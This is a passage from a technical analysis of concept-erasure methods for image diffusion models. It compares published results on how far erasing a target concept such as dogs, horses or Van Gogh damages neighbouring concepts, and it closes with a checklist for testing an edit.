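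TRUST retrains only a few weights in the cross-attention layers to limit the damage. It generates a picture of the target and calculates how strongly each weight affects the CLIP score between the picture and the target's name. It retrains the weights whose effect is more than two standard deviations above the average, and reselects them after every training step. The loss reduces either the number of selected weights or their influence on the noise estimate, and another term trains the model on pictures of other concepts.

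Mansi and colleagues also tried switching off the selected parts without retraining. (They define these parts as single weights but count only 14 for dogs, and Wang and colleagues' version selects whole attention heads.) Switching off 23 parts removed Van Gogh's style but also damaged unrelated pictures, such as a realistic portrait of a man. Switching off the 14 parts for dogs did not stop the model from drawing dogs. These are only example pictures, but they suggest that parts important for one concept are also used for others, and that the model can still draw an object without the parts that seem most important for it.

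The averages for UCE and SAeUron combine very different results for different targets. UCE's neighbour preservation has a standard deviation of 25.1 points. If no score exceeded 100 percent, UCE must have preserved neighbours almost perfectly for four targets and lost more than half of the neighbours' accuracy for the fifth. SAeUron preserved 85.6 percent for cats and 82.5 percent for horses but only 4.3 percent for dogs. This may not be a fair test of SAeUron, because Wang and colleagues set one feature per target to zero, whereas Cywiński and Deja reversed 25 features for horses.

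### Does damage grow with overlap?

The theorem predicts more damage for targets with a higher $\kappa$. This table shows neighbour preservation for three of the methods, along with my count of neighbours that are kinds or parts of the target:

| Target | $\kappa$ | Kinds or parts of the target | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 1 of 6 | 32.0% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
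| Cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 | 27.6% | 72.4% | 87.4% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 14.7% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 | 13.8% | 67.4% | 58.0% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | 1.8% | 63.1% | 93.5% |

STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which both train against attempts to restore the target, follow the prediction exactly. ESD doesn't. It preserved neighbours best for dogs, the target with the highest $\kappa$, but it erased only 75 percent of the dogs, so it may have preserved the neighbours partly because it changed the model less.

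STEREO's results may have another explanation, because the third column puts the targets in the same order as $\kappa$. An edit that removes every dog will also remove puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers. STEREO's 1.8 percent for dogs may therefore result from a successful edit, and the experiment can't separate this effect from accidental damage.

Wang and colleagues later added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, with $\kappa$ rising from 0.37 to 0.83. Nearly all the neighbours are kinds of the target concept, such as cobras for snakes and oaks for trees, so differences in the mix of neighbours can't easily explain a trend. Neighbour preservation, averaged over four methods, fell steadily from 65.0 percent for snakes to 58.8 percent for cars. The direction of this change fits the theorem, but the drop of about six points is small.

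Some of the results for the added targets also seem to contradict each other. After SalUn erased butterflies, reported preservation was 73.1 percent for neighbours and 93.9 percent for controls. Yet the share of neighbour and control pictures that CLIP labelled correctly reportedly fell from 36.0 to 0.9 percent. If the two results describe the same pictures, they can hardly both be right.

Some methods did combine strong erasure with good preservation on individual targets. For castles, SEOT erased 98.0 percent and preserved 98.2 percent of the accuracy on their neighbours, while AdvUnlearn reached 100 and 83.1 percent. For snakes, ESD reached 97.9 and 81.3 percent. Castles and snakes are the two targets with the lowest $\kappa$. Wang and colleagues publish results for individual targets for only seven of the thirteen methods, and none of those seven passed both thresholds on the other eight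 targets. UCE, CPE or TRUST may have passed both on one of the animals.

### SDXL and Flux

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with ESD on two newer models:

| Model | Target | $\kappa$ | Target erased | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% |
| SDXL | Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% |
| SDXL | Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% |
| Flux | Cat | – | 83% | 37.8% |
| Flux | Castle | – | 85% | 40.5% |
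| Flux | Dog | – | 78% | 35.6% |

On SDXL, damage again grows with $\kappa$, though three targets are too few to establish a trend. ESD also passed both thresholds on cats and castles, despite overlaps of 0.65 and 0.72, so a high $\kappa$ doesn't rule out a good result. A value measured on one model also can't be assumed to hold for another, since $\kappa$ for castles is 0.27 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.72 on SDXL.

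For Flux, Wang and colleagues had to measure overlap in the joint attention layers instead. The overlap was about 1 even for airplanes and teapots, so it can't predict which concepts erasure will damage. ESD still reduced accuracy on neighbouring concepts by around 60 percent, while unrelated controls kept at least 95 percent.

Overlap in the text encoder doesn't explain this damage. Using the same method, Wang and colleagues found no overlap between any of the five targets and their neighbours in T5, the text encoder they examined in Flux. The concepts may mix later, when the model combines the text with the picture. The ESD settings differed between models, so the comparison doesn't show that Flux is inherently harder to edit.

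### Are RASteer's retained concepts close neighbours?

All ten targets in these experiments are objects or animals, not artistic styles, particular people or harmful content, which are the usual reasons for unlearning. The experiments also leave out ConceptPrune, FIA, CASteer and RASteer, so nobody has measured how the main methods based on prompt pairs perform on this test.

RASteer's published results look much better than those in the table of methods. When Wu and colleagues erased Snoopy, CLIP still recognised Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu in about 99 percent or more of pictures. But these characters are probably not the concepts most similar to Snoopy. Other cartoon dogs, such as Pluto and Scooby-Doo, would be a harder test, as would real beagles and the boy who appeared in CASteer's Snoopy pictures.

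The same applies to the painters. Wu and colleagues erased Van Gogh and checked Picasso, Rembrandt and Hokusai, who are all easy to tell apart from him. A fair test would check painters closer to him in style, such as Gauguin and Cézanne, and leave them off RASteer's list of protected concepts.

Pictures can also change considerably while their style stays recognisable. After RASteer erased Rembrandt, CLIP still recognised Van Gogh's style in 98.8 percent of pictures, but the FID between those pictures and the unsteered model's was 184, compared with 87 for Hokusai.

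An artist's style can also overlap with the subjects the artist tends to paint. When Mansi and colleagues erased Van Gogh with TRUST, the score for his style fell from 0.883 to 0.183, while the score for the other things in the prompt fell from 0.933 to 0.817. They traced much of the second drop to subjects such as roses and trees. A neighbour list for a painter should therefore include the painter's favourite subjects as well as similar painters.

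### Testing an edit for collateral forgetting

An owner can check for this damage with a modest amount of work:

1. **Define the target.** Decide which related concepts should disappear with it. If the target is "horse", list mares and foals with the target, and donkeys and zebras among the concepts to keep.
2. **Measure overlap before editing.** Run the target and at least ten related concepts through the same sentences, and compare their activations at several layers and steps. For each concept to keep, calculate the share of its activations that lie close to the target's.
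3. **Choose what to test.** Include the closest concepts to keep and a few unrelated controls. If the method uses a list of concepts to protect, leave some close neighbours off that list.
4. **Check the unedited model.** Drop any concept that the model rarely draws or the classifier rarely recognises.
5. **Set the acceptable loss.** Decide how much accuracy each neighbour may lose before looking at any results, so that a good erasure score doesn't influence the choice.
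6. **Edit at several strengths.** Report erasure on named and implied prompts next to the results for each neighbour, and look at some of the pictures.

Fifty pictures per neighbour are enough to detect a serious loss. At an accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error is about 6 points, so detecting smaller differences requires more pictures.

Wang and colleagues' results for horses show the choice an owner would face:

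| Method | Horse erased when named | Horse still drawn when implied | Neighbours preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEOT | 81.5% | 38.5% | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| ESD | 80.0% | 33.5% | 81.1% | 97.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 97.5% | 23.0% | 71.4% | 100.0% |
| STEREO | 100.0% | 7.5% | 14.7% | 27.0% |

A model owner who mainly wants to keep neighbouring concepts could choose SEOT and accept that many prompts about jockeys will still produce horses. If horses must disappear when a prompt names them, AdvUnlearn is the better choice, provided the model can still generate donkeys and zebras well enough. The neighbour score doesn't show whether it can, because it averages donkeys and zebras with mares, stallions and foals. STEREO leaks least, but it also ruins most of the unrelated controls, so few owners would accept it for this target.
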